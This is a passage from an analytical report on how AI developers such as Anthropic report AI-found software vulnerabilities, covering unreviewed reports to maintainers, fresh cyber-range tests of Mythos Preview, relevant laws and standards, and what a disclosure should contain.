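The researchers also ran ReproCue on 100 known bugs and reproduced 64, which allows a better estimate. If the tool reproduces real bugs in AI reviews at the same rate and never reproduces a false one, the 49 successes imply that about 77 of the 100 reviews (49/0.64) described real bugs. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 100%. The margin of error is nearly 20 percentage points because both tests were small, and the estimate will be wrong if the known bugs were easier or harder to reproduce. The 77% estimate is still more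 useful than the 97%, which describes only the reviews that passed two rounds of selection.

### Reports that bypassed Anthropic's reviewers

Anthropic's true-positive rate of 94.2% covers the findings that outside firms have reviewed. By 2 November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them (63%) without that review. Anthropic's dashboard shows the warning "May contain false positives" beside the figure.

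The practice of sending unreviewed reports has grown since the spring. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that professional reviewers validated reports before Anthropic sent them. They added that the company might eventually have to relax this requirement and promised to announce any change publicly in advance. In May, Anthropic disclosed that it had sent 1,129 unreviewed bugs and gave the narrow reason that maintainers had asked for them.

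The explanation in November is broader. Anthropic's dashboard describes direct reporting as one of two ordinary routes to maintainers and adds that it "also happens" when they request untriaged findings, so requests are no longer the only reason for it. Neither account gives the date when the practice began or widened, and the dashboard combines requested and unrequested reports in a single total. The May update came after the first 1,129 reports, so it was not advance notice of them, although one can argue that granting a maintainer's request did not relax the general rule. Anthropic did announce in October that OSS Scanner would send unreviewed reports.

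Sending some findings directly is reasonable, since a maintainer with a capable team may prefer to receive a report today and judge it personally. But this affects what readers can conclude from the total. Reviewers had confirmed 1,862 of the 5,087 reported findings, so their verdicts alone show only that between 37% and 100% of the reports describe real bugs. If the unreviewed reports were as reliable as the reviewed findings, the share would be 96%. If only half of them were real, it would be 68%.

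The dashboard lists 3,635 reports as acknowledged, but a reply that rejects the bug also counts as an acknowledgement, so this figure does not show how many bugs maintainers confirmed. The 629 patches are confirmed successes, but the published total does not show how many followed a review.

The severity figures have the same weakness. In May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs. For 175 of them, about a third, the estimate relied on Claude's rating because nobody else had assessed the bug.

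The shortage of reviewers does not fully explain the direct reports. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 reports through the reviewed route. Some of the difference is known bugs that need no report, and Anthropic attributes much of the backlog to limited capacity for reporting. So thousands of checked findings were waiting while a larger number of unchecked ones went to maintainers.

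Anthropic could make this useful evidence by publishing maintainers' verdicts separately for the two routes. Direct reports are not a random sample of the candidates, but they include findings that never went through the firms' queue, and the people judging them do not work for Anthropic. For example, the curl project reviewed 45 findings from OSS Scanner and judged that most were real bugs but only five were vulnerabilities.

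### Checking the list and testing the model

An evaluator can give the model new tasks and record how often it succeeds, instead of checking what the developer found. Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on its two cyber ranges, which simulate multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both.

The institute built the tasks, so it knew what success required and did not need to argue with maintainers about what counts as a vulnerability. It also knew how many attempts the model made, while a developer's list usually contains only the successes. The table compares what each method can establish.

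| Claim | Random check of the developer's list | Fresh test of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the listed flaws are real | Yes | No |
| The model can carry out a whole attack | Only if the list includes working attacks | Yes, under the test's conditions |
| The model is better than an earlier one | Only if both searched the same code with similar effort | Yes, if both take the same test |
| The developer left out dangerous results | No | It can raise the suspicion |

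A model could complete both ranges and still produce a list of vulnerabilities that is half false, because an attacker needs only one working route. A list could also be 95% accurate but consist of shallow flaws that no attacker would use. The fresh test is usually more direct evidence for a regulator deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards, while someone relying on the number 37,966 needs a check of the list.

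Fresh tests also have limits. A simulated network may be simpler than a real one, and the model version that the company gives the institute to test may differ from the one that produced the list.

In June, Epoch AI, an independent research group, reviewed public evidence on Mythos Preview from many sources. It concluded that the model was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The long lists of vulnerabilities are mainly evidence about finding flaws, but they do not resolve this uncertainty because they do not show what older models would have found in the same code with the same budget.

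A review of this kind can compare one company's claims with everyone else's results, but it depends on what others have published and how they define their terms. For example, Epoch AI's count of four false positives in the first curl scan included at least one genuine bug. Such a review also provides no information about candidates that remain secret.

### What laws and standards ask for

Lawmakers wrote the main rules for advanced AI with safety tests in mind, before companies began publishing tens of thousands of findings. None of the laws and standards below, as first adopted or published, requires a developer to say how it chose which findings would be checked.

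Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, covers the most capable models and requires companies to send a report to the EU's AI Office before release. For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the company must supply more if the office asks.

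The Code thus provides for regulators to see more than examples the developer has picked. But if all five transcripts are free of a given problem, the office can be 95% confident only that the problem affects fewer than 45% of the transcripts they were drawn from. The company also supplies the samples, and they go to the regulator, not to the public. The office could get much better evidence by requesting a few hundred transcripts and generating the random seed itself.

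California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to issue a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. A company can meet this duty by naming the evaluators without explaining who selected the material they saw. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That prohibition might cover a fabricated true-positive rate, but an accurately reported rate from a badly chosen sample is harder to call false.

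New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The bill the legislature passed in June would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Such records would help an evaluator retest the model, but a reader could not learn from them why reviewers had examined one finding and not another.

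STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in August 2025 for reporting tests of whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons, requires more statistical detail. Under STREAM, developers should report the number of test items, how they graded the answers, how well human graders agreed, and the uncertainty of the results. Most of this would apply easily to vulnerability findings, but a version for vulnerability lists would have to add a rule for choosing which results people check. STREAM has less need for such a rule because the model answers every question in a fixed set.

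The audit proposals of Brundage and colleagues and of Kalkar and colleagues would give outsiders more power to obtain such information. But an auditor's access to the whole list will be much less useful if the company still chooses which findings to discuss. One sentence in the auditing rules could prevent this by requiring the auditor to draw the sample from a list the company has already finalized.

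### What a disclosure should contain

Anthropic could supply most of the following from records it already keeps. For OpenAI's Codex Security, the most useful addition would be the true-positive rate itself, with the number of findings behind it. A disclosure of AI findings should contain:

- The number of findings on a stated date, after merging duplicates by a published rule.
- The number that entered and left each stage, including findings that software rejected or staff withdrew.
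- The rule for choosing which findings people checked. If the choice was random, readers need the selection probabilities; if severe or easily reproduced findings came first, the disclosure should state that.
- Who checked the findings, who chose and paid the checkers, and whether they knew the model's ratings.
- The definition of a real finding, with separate rates for flaws that are new, that an attacker can reach and that are severe.
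- A confidence interval for any random sample, and worst-case bounds where the selection was not random.
- Separate totals for reviewed and unreviewed reports to maintainers, with the maintainers' verdicts on each.
- The number of attempts, the computing cost and the model versions that produced the list.
- A dated note of every change in the process since the last disclosure.
- A commitment to the full list that outsiders can later compare with the published details.
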